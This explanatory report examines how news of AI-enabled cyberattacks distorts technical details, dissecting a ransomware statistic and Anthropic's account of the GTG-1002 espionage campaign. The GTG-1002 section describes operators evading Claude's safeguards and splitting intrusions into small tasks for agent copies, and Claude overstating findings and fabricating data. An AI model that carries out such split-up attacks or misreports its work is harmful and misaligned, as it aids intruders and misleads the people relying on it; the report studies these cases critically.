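# How reporting on AI-enabled cyberattacks gets the technical details wrong

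## What AI-enabled attacks are and how news of them travels

An *AI-enabled attack* is a cyberattack or fraud in which the attacker used an AI system for at least one step. The term covers anything from a chatbot polishing one phishing email to software searching a network and copying the data without a person operating it. Few people see the evidence that would show how much the AI did. Most learn about an attack from the press, security vendors' blogs, government alerts, or AI-written summaries.

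Details can change as news of an attack spreads. In an invented example, an investigator examines a break-in at a firm that supplies hospitals. The intruder logged in with a stolen password and then ran a script that copied files for eleven minutes. The comments in the script read like a language model's work, so the investigator writes that the intruder probably had AI help with it. The investigator's employer announces an "AI-assisted attack on healthcare", and by the end of the week a headline reads "AI breaks into hospital in eleven minutes". But the intruder got in with a stolen password, the victim was a hospital supplier, and the eleven minutes were spent copying files.

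### The ways AI can be involved

Security companies classify these attacks in different ways. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* sorts them by autonomy, from a person using AI as a tool to an AI that acts while a person only sets the goal. This report uses four simpler categories, kept separate because they call for different defences.

A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) helps draft *AI-written* code or text, and a person does the rest. The victim still receives an ordinary program or email. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) that AI changes how someone writes the code, not how the code runs. Products that watch what a program does therefore still catch it. Sophos advises defenders to prepare instead for more campaigns, more variants and quicker revisions.

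AI authorship is hard to prove afterwards, and investigators often rely on the style of the code. In the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), analysts expressed high confidence that a model had helped criminals find and exploit a software flaw. They pointed to the attack script's textbook layout, its tutorial-like comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Style is decent evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw. The analysts therefore also relied on the type of flaw, a logic error of a kind that language models are good at spotting.

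*Model-calling* malware consults a language model while it runs. The file contains a prompt and usually an API key, a password-like string that identifies a customer to the model's provider. On the victim's machine, the program sends the prompt to the model, sometimes with a description of what it has found there, and carries out the commands that come back. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by researchers at the security company SentinelOne, explains that the malicious logic may not exist until the model replies. A scanner that compares files with known bad code therefore has less to match.

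The researchers exploited this dependence by searching for the keys and prompts. The method is rough. The key search returned more than 7,000 samples, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, and most were harmless files in which someone had leaked a key. A provider can also cripple malware by revoking the key it relies on, at least until the attacker supplies another. Google Threat Intelligence Group has described a phone backdoor whose operators can replace the key remotely. Defenders can watch for unexpected traffic to model providers. Malware that carried its own model would need no key and send no such traffic, but in 2026 Sophos still knew of no real example.

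Unit 42 concluded that none of the AI-related malware on its customers' machines needed a new detection method. But it describes none of the five malware families it found there as calling a model, so its conclusion is limited reassurance about malware that does.

In an *agent-run* attack, the model carries out steps of the intrusion itself. An agent is a program that gives a model tools, such as a network scanner, and runs it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the program performs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines ready-made software of this sort as "agentic offensive frameworks" in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It says the frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations. Andy Piazza,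 who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, explained why the techniques are familiar in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*: the way into a computer depends on that computer's technology, not on the technology used to attack it.

Most of CISA's advice is old: organisations should install security updates, take systems off the open internet and adopt logins that resist phishing. But they now have less time to act. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists signs of an agent, including faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and use of passwords the agent has just discovered. The FBI wants computers to revoke a stolen login or isolate an infected machine automatically, and people to review the decision afterwards. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google's analysts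 found that attackers' current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

*AI-branded* malware borrows only the name of an AI product. For example, someone looking for a chatbot installs a password stealer instead. The remedy is to download software only from its maker, with ordinary malware detection as a backup. Such malware is not an AI-enabled attack unless the attacker also used AI for some step, but it still gets included in counts of AI-enabled attacks.

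Unit 42, for example, included in its collection programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the filename. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* reserves the term "AI malware" for software whose core development or behaviour depends on generative AI. The same file can therefore be AI malware at one company and not at another. Some "AI incidents" are also not attacks that use AI. Sophos observes that a 300% rise in such incidents would mean nothing if the total mixed phishing emails written by a model with cases where a company's own coding agent accidentally installed a poisoned component.

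### From evidence to headline

*Threat intelligence* is published or shared analysis of who carries out attacks and what tools and methods they use. It starts with people who have evidence, and usually none of them has all of it. An incident responder has the victim's logs and files but seldom the attacker's exchanges with an AI model. The company that runs the model has those exchanges but may not know whether the commands in them worked. Security companies have *telemetry*, data their products send back from the machines they protect, which shows what reached real users.

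Telemetry covers only one company's customers over a certain period, and even careful analysts can forget this limit. Unit 42 searched its endpoint telemetry for 405 AI-related samples, found 12, and concluded that about 97% exist only in research collections and testing environments. The search established only that the other 393 did not turn up on the Palo Alto Networks customers' machines it covered between December 2024 and June 2025.

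A *primary report* is the account by whoever examined the evidence directly: the incident responder, malware analyst, AI company or research team. These investigators can check nearly all of what they write about their own evidence, but their readers can check much less. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations and leaves out details that would identify the victims. The victims are owed that anonymity, but it prevents outsiders from contacting them to check the report.

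Some primary reports include *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as a file fingerprint or server address that others can use to look for the same attack and check the report. A fingerprint is a string computed from a file's contents, which another analyst can use to find the identical file and examine it. Addresses become less reliable over time. The FBI warned recipients of its own list that an address may since have passed to a harmless service, and told them to investigate before blocking anything. Even a current address does not show that AI was involved in the attack.

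Analysts who obtain a file still have to work out what it was for. A *proof of concept* is code written to show that an attack is possible, not to carry one out, and researchers' proofs of concept sit in the same public collections as criminals' malware. Unit 42 looked for signs that a file was a proof of concept, such as ransom demands naming an account nobody could withdraw the money from, attacks aimed at the author's own machine, and diagnostic messages that a criminal would have turned off.

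Every later account is a *secondary report*, based on a primary report rather than on the evidence. The first is often a press release. Its writers are colleagues of the investigators and could check each sentence with them, but they also have a product to promote. Recorded Future, which itself sells threat intelligence, counted four "first-ever" reports of AI malware or AI attacks between July and November 2025 and judged that vendors seemed quick to claim more than anyone could independently verify.

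A journalist can read the primary report, consult outside experts and put questions to the source, but has little time to do so. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has an estimated reading time of 32 minutes. Markovic's story about it, a one-minute read, appeared less than eleven hours later. Despite its length, the story kept the important part, Google's caveat that the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same. Journalists also have to work without the details a source withholds. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that, after CISA wrote of "numerous incidents", a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

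Summaries come next, in newsletters, vendors' round-ups and AI answers to questions. The person or AI writing a summary can follow the link back to the primary report. A writer who uses only the news story accepts everything in it, including the headline, without checking.

News of an attack reaches databases and policy papers last. A database entry reduces an account to fields, so an investigator's "probably" is lost when the field reads "AI used: yes". Compilers can compare several accounts, but this helps only if the accounts are independent. One shortcut at this stage is the *actor-level count*, which counts every attack by a group said to use AI as an AI attack, without evidence about the individual attacks. Policy papers in turn inform *threat models*, structured accounts of who could do what harm, by what steps and with what probability, which people use to choose defences or policy.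 A threat model for AI needs an estimate of *uplift*, the extra ability an attacker gains from AI compared with the tools available without it, and a tally of attacks in which AI played some part does not provide that estimate.

Government alerts don't belong to a single stage of this route. CISA responded to incidents itself but also refers readers to blog posts by Google and Microsoft. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), which covers one of the agent frameworks, cites other people's research in numbered references for many of its key facts. One is that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Readers will naturally take this for the FBI's own measurement. If the company that first published the figure then cited the FBI as confirmation, the result would be *circular reporting*, in which a claim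 appears to have several independent sources but goes back to only one.

The wording of these alerts can also mislead. Both agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. The FBI uses the phrase for systems that run on commercial models such as Claude and GPT. An editor abroad who took it literally would greatly overstate what the FBI reported.

### Kinds of error

An account of an attack can go wrong on five questions. The table applies each to the invented break-in at the hospital supplier.

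| Error of | Question | Faulty version | What the investigator found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did an attack happen? | Intruders broke into a hospital | They broke into a supplier; no hospital had an intruder |
| Role | What did the AI do? | AI broke in | AI probably helped write one script |
| Mechanism | How did it work technically? | The malware consulted a language model as it ran | The script contained fixed commands |
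| Quantity | How much, or how fast? | The break-in took eleven minutes | The copying took eleven minutes |
| Scope | How widely does the finding apply? | AI intruders are sweeping through healthcare | One firm had one intruder |

Errors of occurrence more often begin when someone mistakes a proof of concept for a real attack. Any of the five types of error can also understate AI's part. If the intruder had used an AI agent to search the supplier's network, a story that reported "a stolen password, nothing new" would contain an error of role.

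A *confabulated detail* is a specific technical statement presented as fact that no primary evidence supports. A person or an AI may produce it, and the term does not imply intent to deceive. The claim that the break-in took eleven minutes is one, because nobody measured how long it took. Exaggeration overstates something that the evidence does contain, as when a report calls an attack "AI-assisted" because AI probably helped with one script. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart, but a workable test is whether an editor could fix the sentence by toning it down or would have to delete it.

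Investigators publish while they are still working and revise later, so early reports can contain honest errors that the evidence supported at the time. The FBI alert of 13 November 2026 reported a compromise that gave access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. Six days later, the copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) described only "attempted sign-ins", possibly because the FBI had corrected the alert. Such errors cause trouble mostly when nobody updates the copies.

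Forecasts need separate treatment because they may come true. Markovic reports that Google's researchers expect agent frameworks to grow stealthier, and a writer can fairly print that as an expectation. Writing in November 2026 that "AI frameworks now slip past defenders unseen" would have turned the forecast into a confabulated detail and contradicted the same researchers' finding about noisy traces. True statements can also become outdated. In mid-2026 Sophos called agent-run attacks "still rare in the wild", but by the end of November CISA had responded to numerous incidents in the United States alone. A writer who repeated Sophos's sentence in December without the date would be making an error, even though Sophos had not.

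## The view that AI's part in attacks is routinely overstated

Several researchers who track criminals for a living think that most errors about AI overstate its part in attacks. They consider these errors routine and blame them mainly on money. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, uses the word "cyberslop" for baseless claims about AI threats that trusted institutions publish for profit. Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, complains that technology companies have been "disguising marketing blog posts as academic research". Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which studies underground forums, use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that advertise a technology's power while appearing to criticise it.

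People who hold this view think the usual report claims more for AI than its evidence supports. They can still accept that plenty of criminals use AI.

### Who gains from an alarming number

The argument from incentives is that security vendors can exaggerate threats with little risk and sell more by doing so. Their customers have no way to inspect the evidence behind most claims about attacks, and if the attacks never come, the product seems to have worked. Exaggeration also helps sell new products, since customers facing a familiar threat need only the product they already have.

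Other people gain from the same number. A statistic with a university's name on it helps a security chief persuade executives to pay for the product. The university group gets attention and sponsors, and the trade press gets a headline. The term "criti-hype" fits AI companies best, because a warning that a model could run a criminal campaign by itself also implies that the model is very capable, which is what the company tells its paying customers. Each of these groups can repeat the figure in good faith after hearing it from another, and none of them gains anything by challenging it.

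This explains well how a false number could survive, but it is a weaker reason to think any particular number is false, because companies can also have a motive to play down AI's role. Unit 42 concluded that the AI-related malware on its customers' machines needed no new detection method, which suited its parent company, a seller of the existing methods. Someone still has to check the claim itself, as Beaumont and Hutchins did with a paper on ransomware.

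### How MIT and Safe Security reached 80%

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) has the subtitle "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and its executive summary repeats the claim without qualification. Michael Siegel directs the cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Sander Zeijlemaker is an affiliate of the group. The other two authors were a co-founder and a threat researcher of Safe Security, which sells products for managing cyber risk.

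Several pages in, Siegel and colleagues narrow the claim, writing that 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024, or 2,272 of 2,811, "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". This figure counts all the recorded events attributed to eight criminal groups that they labelled as users of AI. The eight groups' totals add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues do not describe checking any individual attack for the use of AI.

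The figure of 2,811 covers only ten ransomware groups, although the paper calls it the total of recorded ransomware events and most readers would take it for all the ransomware on record. A later table lists incidents by those ten groups, and its column for 2024 also adds up to exactly 2,811. The percentage therefore compares eight groups with ten. The 539 supposedly AI-free incidents are those of the other two, Play (340) and Medusa (199), and every other ransomware group is missing. The table's heading also describes all ten groups, including Play and Medusa, as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

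Elsewhere in the paper, the 80% has a different meaning. According to the text beneath a chart, the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. That figure measures how concentrated the business is, regardless of whether anyone used AI.

Everything then depends on the eight labels, each supported by a single footnote. For LockBit, the largest group, the footnote cites CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, an advisory written with the FBI and partners in six other countries. The agencies list dozens of ordinary tools that attackers used alongside LockBit, from file compressors to password extractors, but never state that the group used AI. They mention AI only once, warning in general advice about staff training that phishing emails written with systems such as ChatGPT are harder to recognise. The advisory also dates from June 2023, so it could not have documented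 anything LockBit did in 2024.

The paper's footnote for RansomHub cites *#StopRansomware* (2024), by the FBI and CISA. The advisory explains how the group's attackers break in, move through a network, copy data and encrypt files, and it does not mention AI. The paper also cites CISA advisories for ALPHV (also called BlackCat) and BlackBasta. Beaumont objected that CISA's reports never mentioned AI. The line about ChatGPT makes his objection slightly too strong, but that line does not support the paper's claim, because it does not concern LockBit.

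The remaining four labels rest on web pages. For Akira, the paper cites a page on the site AkiraDecryptor, headlined that the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". It uses this forecast about 2025 as evidence for labelling 314 attacks in 2024. For Cactus, it cites a post by Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, on how the company detected and stopped the group's ransomware. For DragonForce, it cites a page by the security company Halcyon about one attack on one firm. Neither the Darktrace nor the Halcyon title mentions any use of AI by the criminals. The exception is FunkSec, which researchers at the security company Check Point described as "AI-powered ransomware" in the title of their report.

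The table shows how much the result depends on these labels. The last column gives the share that remains after reclassifying a group, and all the groups above it, as not using AI.

| Group | Incidents in 2024 | Source for the AI label | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Government advisory of June 2023 | 51.8% |
| RansomHub | 548 | Government advisory of August 2024 | 32.3% |
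| BlackBasta | 189 | Government advisory | 25.6% |
| ALPHV | 155 | Government advisory | 20.1% |
| Akira | 314 | Forecast for 2025 | 8.9% |
| Cactus | 93 | Post on stopping the ransomware | 5.6% |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page on a single attack | 2.6% |
| FunkSec | 74 | Report on the group's use of AI | 0% |

(The authors' own list of the eight swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta. Their text and their later table have them as above, and the total is the same either way.)

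If a reader accepts only the label for FunkSec, the figure falls from 80.83% to 2.6%. The lower figure isn't a reliable estimate of AI use, since members of the other groups may well have used chatbots without leaving any trace. But because checking the footnotes can change the result this much, the 80.83% figure did not measure how often attackers used AI.

### The trouble with counting by group

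Better sourcing would not have fixed the method, because a ransomware "group" often works like a franchise. LockBit's core members maintain the software and rent it to outside affiliates, who carry out the attacks. CISA and its partners warn that LockBit has many unconnected affiliates, whose methods differ significantly from one attack to the next. Proof that one affiliate wrote a phishing email with ChatGPT would not show that the others used AI. Affiliates also move between groups. According to an FBI and CISA advisory, RansomHub has attracted prominent affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV, who presumably brought their habits with them.

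If AI helped in one in ten attacks by each of the eight groups, the true share of the 2,811 incidents would be about 8%. The actor-level count would still be 80.83%, even if the real rate were one in a thousand. The actor-level count could also be too low, since it classes Play and Medusa as using no AI without any evidence.

Counting by group makes sense when AI went into something that every attack shares. If a model helped to write FunkSec's encryption program, every attack with that program involved AI, at least in the weak sense that AI wrote some of the code. The count would still not measure whether the AI made any difference. CrowdStrike, a large security company, also counts by group in a better-known figure, an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries that use AI.

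Siegel and colleagues list 29 "threat actors" who use AI but never say what qualified a group for that label. The sentence that should explain the selection breaks off after "the ones for whom resources represent". Hutchins infers that a group qualified if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", which is fair given the missing explanation.

Their technical descriptions are no more careful. They present WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, but both were 2017 worms that copied themselves from machine to machine by fixed rules, and neither contained any AI. They list EyeSpy among recent examples of autonomous malware, although their own footnote gives its title as "EyeSpy: Proof-of-concept", so this is an error of occurrence. They cite Emotet and Ryuk as cases of AI-assisted spreading, but then describe malware guessing weak passwords and refer only to "AI-like features".

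The paper's most specific claim is that LockBit 3.0 "uses AI models to determine the optimal time to launch encryption", often at night or at weekends. CISA and its partners describe no such model. They say LockBit 3.0 shuts down security software, deletes backup copies and refuses to infect computers set to certain languages. A programmer can write all of this as fixed instructions, and can schedule encryption for a weekend the same way. Unless someone produces the model, this detail is confabulated.

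The same confusion affects the paper's list of what AI-powered ransomware can do, which includes skipping unimportant files to save time, with a group called Clop as the example. RansomHub's program also saves time, according to the FBI and CISA, by encrypting about a megabyte of a large file, skipping the next two megabytes and repeating. It generally leaves executable programs alone. Ransomware can be this selective by following a short list of rules its author wrote.

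### Spread, criticism and withdrawal

MIT Sloan promoted the finding in an article by Zach Church, a copy of which appears on the site Notas Pampeanas. Church described the attacks as powered by AI and called the ten "AI associated" groups "AI-generated ransomware threat actors", which literally means that an AI created the criminals.

The trade press repeated the statistic in September 2025. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that it "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data. On the same day Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported that "only 20% remain non-AI-based". TechRadar used the same figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. That 20% consisted of incidents involving Play and Medusa, and nobody had shown that either group wasn't using AI. By November the statistic had reached sales material. *The AI Paradox*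 (2025), from the cloud-services company Expedient, applied the 80% to "current ransomware attacks" and credited only MIT Sloan, leaving out a vendor's part in the research.

These writers added some errors, but the worst one was already in the paper. Its eighth page describes "attacks by groups said to use AI", but its title calls them "AI-driven attacks". Some journalists also mistook the paper for a primary report. It took its AI labels from other people's pages, so it was a secondary report on whether the attacks used AI, and journalists who wanted the evidence had to go to those pages.

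In a Mastodon thread quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it claimed, without any evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI. Beaumont said this was untrue, adding, "I monitor many of them". Hutchins also claimed to have tracked many of the groups at work and said they did not use AI.

The critics are right about the evidence, as the footnotes show. Their claims that the groups did not use AI are harder to accept as stated. Someone who monitors a group sees its victims, its software and perhaps some of its conversations, but will usually miss a criminal asking a chatbot to correct an email. The critics' monitoring makes extensive use of AI unlikely, but readers cannot inspect it, just as they could not inspect Safe Security's data. Hutchins also objected that several of the groups had died out before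 2023. That is a fair criticism of the paper's illustrations, which include defunct groups such as Maze and Conti, but none of those groups contributes to the 2,272.

TechRadar and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* both mention that Google's AI search summaries also rejected the 80% figure. This adds little evidence, because Google generates those summaries from web pages, which by then probably included the critics' posts.

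Beaumont alleged that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on Safe Security's advisory board and that the paper did not disclose this. The title page shows that two of the authors work for Safe Security, but the body of the paper doesn't mention advisory-board seats. The paper recommends AI-driven measurement of risk as one defence, with a footnote to Safe Security's own blog. Techzine reports that the company was funding the collaboration. According to a meeting summary from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, which links to the paper, Siegel also moderated a panel on AI for cybersecurity with a speaker from Safe Security. None of this proves that money shaped the result, but it closely matches the incentive argument, because a company that sells AI-based defence had a university's name on a paper that found companies urgently need it.

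Techzine's coverage of the scandal slightly misstated Beaumont's allegation. It said two MIT professors were on "the board" of Safe Security, which most readers would take to mean the directors who oversee the company. Beaumont had alleged that they were on an advisory board, which usually has no such power.

MIT Sloan took the paper down in the autumn of 2025, leaving a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave its promotional article a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the old one's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. The paper's executive summary states without qualification that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", though TechRadar took Siegel's comments to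 mean that the paper had never asserted a definitive global percentage.

The paper's numbers don't support the first of those points, that AI use is increasing. The table of ten groups also covers 2023, when the same eight groups had 2,262 of 2,751 incidents, or 82.2%. By the paper's method, AI's share of ransomware fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, while language models improved quickly and became far more widely available. AI use by criminals very probably did grow, but the method could not detect it because the groups' labels never change, so the percentage changes only when the groups' shares of incidents do.

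No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026, more than a year after the promise. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), covering the last quarter of that year, mentions neither a revision nor a correction. It announces a different study, by Stuart Madnick and Angelica Marotta, that draws on more than 70 documented AI-related incidents. A set of 70 cases cannot yield a worldwide percentage, but it at least starts from incidents rather than groups. The newsletter also reports that Siegel co-wrote a paper that found AI ineffective for managing cyber risk in industrial systems when data are scarce and noisy. This complicates the story about incentives, because that finding is unlikely to please a sponsor that sells AI products.

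### How far one bad paper goes

In this episode, a false statistic about AI attacks carried a famous university's name, passed through its press office and reached several publications without anyone checking it, but one case doesn't show that this is typical. Critics write about the worst reports they find, with good reason, so their examples don't show how common such errors are. Hutchins describes the paper as a small part of a growing trend, but he also calls it especially egregious, which makes it a poor sample of that trend. The post names no other case.

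Testing whether reports routinely overstate AI's part in attacks would require choosing a set of reports before knowing which were wrong and comparing each with its evidence. People who hold this view can cite broader data, such as the Cambridge group's study of criminal forums and Unit 42's count of samples that reached real machines, but these mostly concern how much criminals use AI. They are only indirect evidence of overstatement, because AI use could be rare and accurately reported as rare.

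Still, this case is stronger evidence than a single anecdote usually is, because the error was so easy to find. Finding it only required adding up two columns and checking the footnotes. MIT Sloan's press office had months to do this, and the trade publications could have done it in an afternoon. If an error this plain lasted from April until the autumn, subtler ones probably last longer in reports that cite private evidence and have no footnotes. That is a reason to expect more undetected overstatement than the known cases suggest, and equally to expect undetected understatement, since people who didn't check an alarming figure presumably wouldn't have checked a reassuring one.

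The paper's data are also old, ending in February 2025, before the agent-run intrusions that CISA and the FBI described in their November 2026 alerts. Anyone who responded to the 80% affair by discounting every report of AI in an attack would have discounted those alerts too.

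## The view that the reports are broadly right and disbelief is the greater danger

Other people in security accept that companies exaggerate, but think that habitual disbelief does more harm. They believe attackers use AI much as the published reports describe, and that defenders who dismiss those reports as advertising will prepare too late. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises security chiefs, makes this case most directly.

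### The case against cynicism

Forrester argues that a security team that dismisses a report as hype also misses whatever is true in it. This does the most harm when only the company that runs the model has the evidence. If that company stays silent, nobody outside it learns how attackers are using its product.

Forrester also thinks critics apply the wrong standard. The industry spent years complaining that companies hide their security failures, and AI companies are now volunteering evidence that criminals misused their products. An ordinary-looking attack is not a reason to dismiss a report either, because attackers have added AI to methods, such as phishing, that already worked.

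The AI companies make a similar argument for publishing early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it hopes its findings will help other developers recognise the same patterns. It can sometimes see a propaganda campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and waiting for outside confirmation would waste that early warning.

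Forrester concedes that AI companies' reports are marketing, meant to show customers that the companies caught the attackers. It also recommends the reports to security chiefs as "ammo" for winning bigger budgets, one of the incentives that critics of the MIT ransomware paper complained about. The argument for listening to AI companies is that they can see evidence others can't. But if only one company can see the evidence, nobody else can check its report, which is a reason to want more proof from it.

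### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Its investigators spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims, and on 13 November the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

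The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. They evaded Claude's safeguards, and the framework then divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of the model.

A person began by naming a target. The copies of Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it, then waited for someone to approve the break-in. Once inside, the copies collected passwords, tried them on other systems, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. People approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

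Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. Some passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were already public. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What "80–90%" measures

The most widely repeated figure was that AI had done 80–90% of the work. In the full report, this is a share of "all tactical work", with people contributing an estimated 10–20% of "total effort". In Anthropic's shorter summary, published alongside the report, the same figure is a share of "the campaign", which most readers would take to include choosing the targets and building the tools. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but never says what unit it counted.

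AI's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. The full report gives timings for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, AI did between 86% and 99% of the work in these examples. Its share would be close to zero if measured by critical decisions, because people made those, and close to 100% if measured by requests to the model, because the framework sent them automatically. At the peak it often sent several per second, a speed that Anthropic had misstated and corrected the next day.

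Anthropic's summary estimates "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign. The full report describes a separate campaign against each target, so 30 complete campaigns would have required 120 to 180 decisions. The real number was probably much lower because most of the attacks failed.

Neither figure seems to count the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He also said that Claude could not move from listing a target's systems to testing them until a person had reviewed the list, and he called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

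Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This figure is more useful than the percentage because it estimates uplift by comparing the attack with one carried out without AI. The percentage doesn't measure uplift, since an old-fashioned network scanner also does nearly all its work unattended. But the estimate is one employee's judgement, with no published calculation behind it.

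### Objections and replies

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, other organisations could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), suspected that Anthropic left them out to avoid being challenged. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on suspected Chinese hackers who seemed to be using language models.

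Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company. This answers the charge, at least for those partners, that the report gave defenders nothing to work with. But nobody else can use those indicators to check the report, and none of the partners seems to have publicly confirmed the details.

Critics also objected that the attackers' tools were ordinary. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compared AI with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that many researchers think has not made attacks much worse. Anthropic agrees, reporting that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source software, but finds this worrying because other groups could assemble the same tools. Beaumont expected no operational impact because existing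 defences detect such tools. He may be right about any single attack, but defenders will face more attacks if one operator can do the work of ten.

Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17% and noted that good defences could explain it just as well as bad AI could. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 organisations, so the rate is weak evidence for either side.

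Dan Tentler, a security specialist, asked Ars Technica why models give attackers what they want "90% of the time" while everyone else has to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Tentler misreads the figure, which is the share of the work the AI did, not how often it succeeded. According to Anthropic, the attackers had the same trouble as everyone else and checked the output.

The attribution to China is harder to assess. The report gives no method for it, and SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely watched American service when they could run their own models, and speculated that they wanted publicity. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that matched the interests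 of China's Ministry of State Security, a nine-to-six working day with weekends off, and a pause during a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, since other people share the time zone and anyone can fake a schedule. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published it.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. This accusation identifies no error in the report. A more specific worry, which has received less attention, is that Anthropic's investigators used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data from the campaign but did not explain in the report how they checked its output. By their own account, Claude had fabricated results for the attackers.

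Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, took a position between the two camps. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. More than a year later, the public evidence on those points has changed little. The campaign has since been added to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and its inclusion makes it look better established than it is. The entry lists more than twenty techniques but cites a single source for nearly all of them.

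Some people on both sides of the dispute conflated the claim that AI-enabled attacks are serious with the claim that Anthropic's account of this one was accurate. Some sceptics concluded from the missing evidence that models could not carry out such attacks at all, while some believers trusted the percentage because they considered the threat serious. The events of 2026 mainly test the claim that AI-enabled attacks are serious.

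### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In February 2026 the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks, starting in December 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so the records can't each describe a different living resident. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the same day, and such timing makes sceptics suspicious.

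The evidence was nevertheless much better than for GTG-1002. Gambit found the attacker's materials, including long conversations with Claude, exposed on the internet. Anthropic investigated, confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also describes a direct analysis of the attacker's files and AI logs. These findings weaken the claim that only AI companies can see how criminals use their models, since outsiders can see it too when criminals leave their records exposed.

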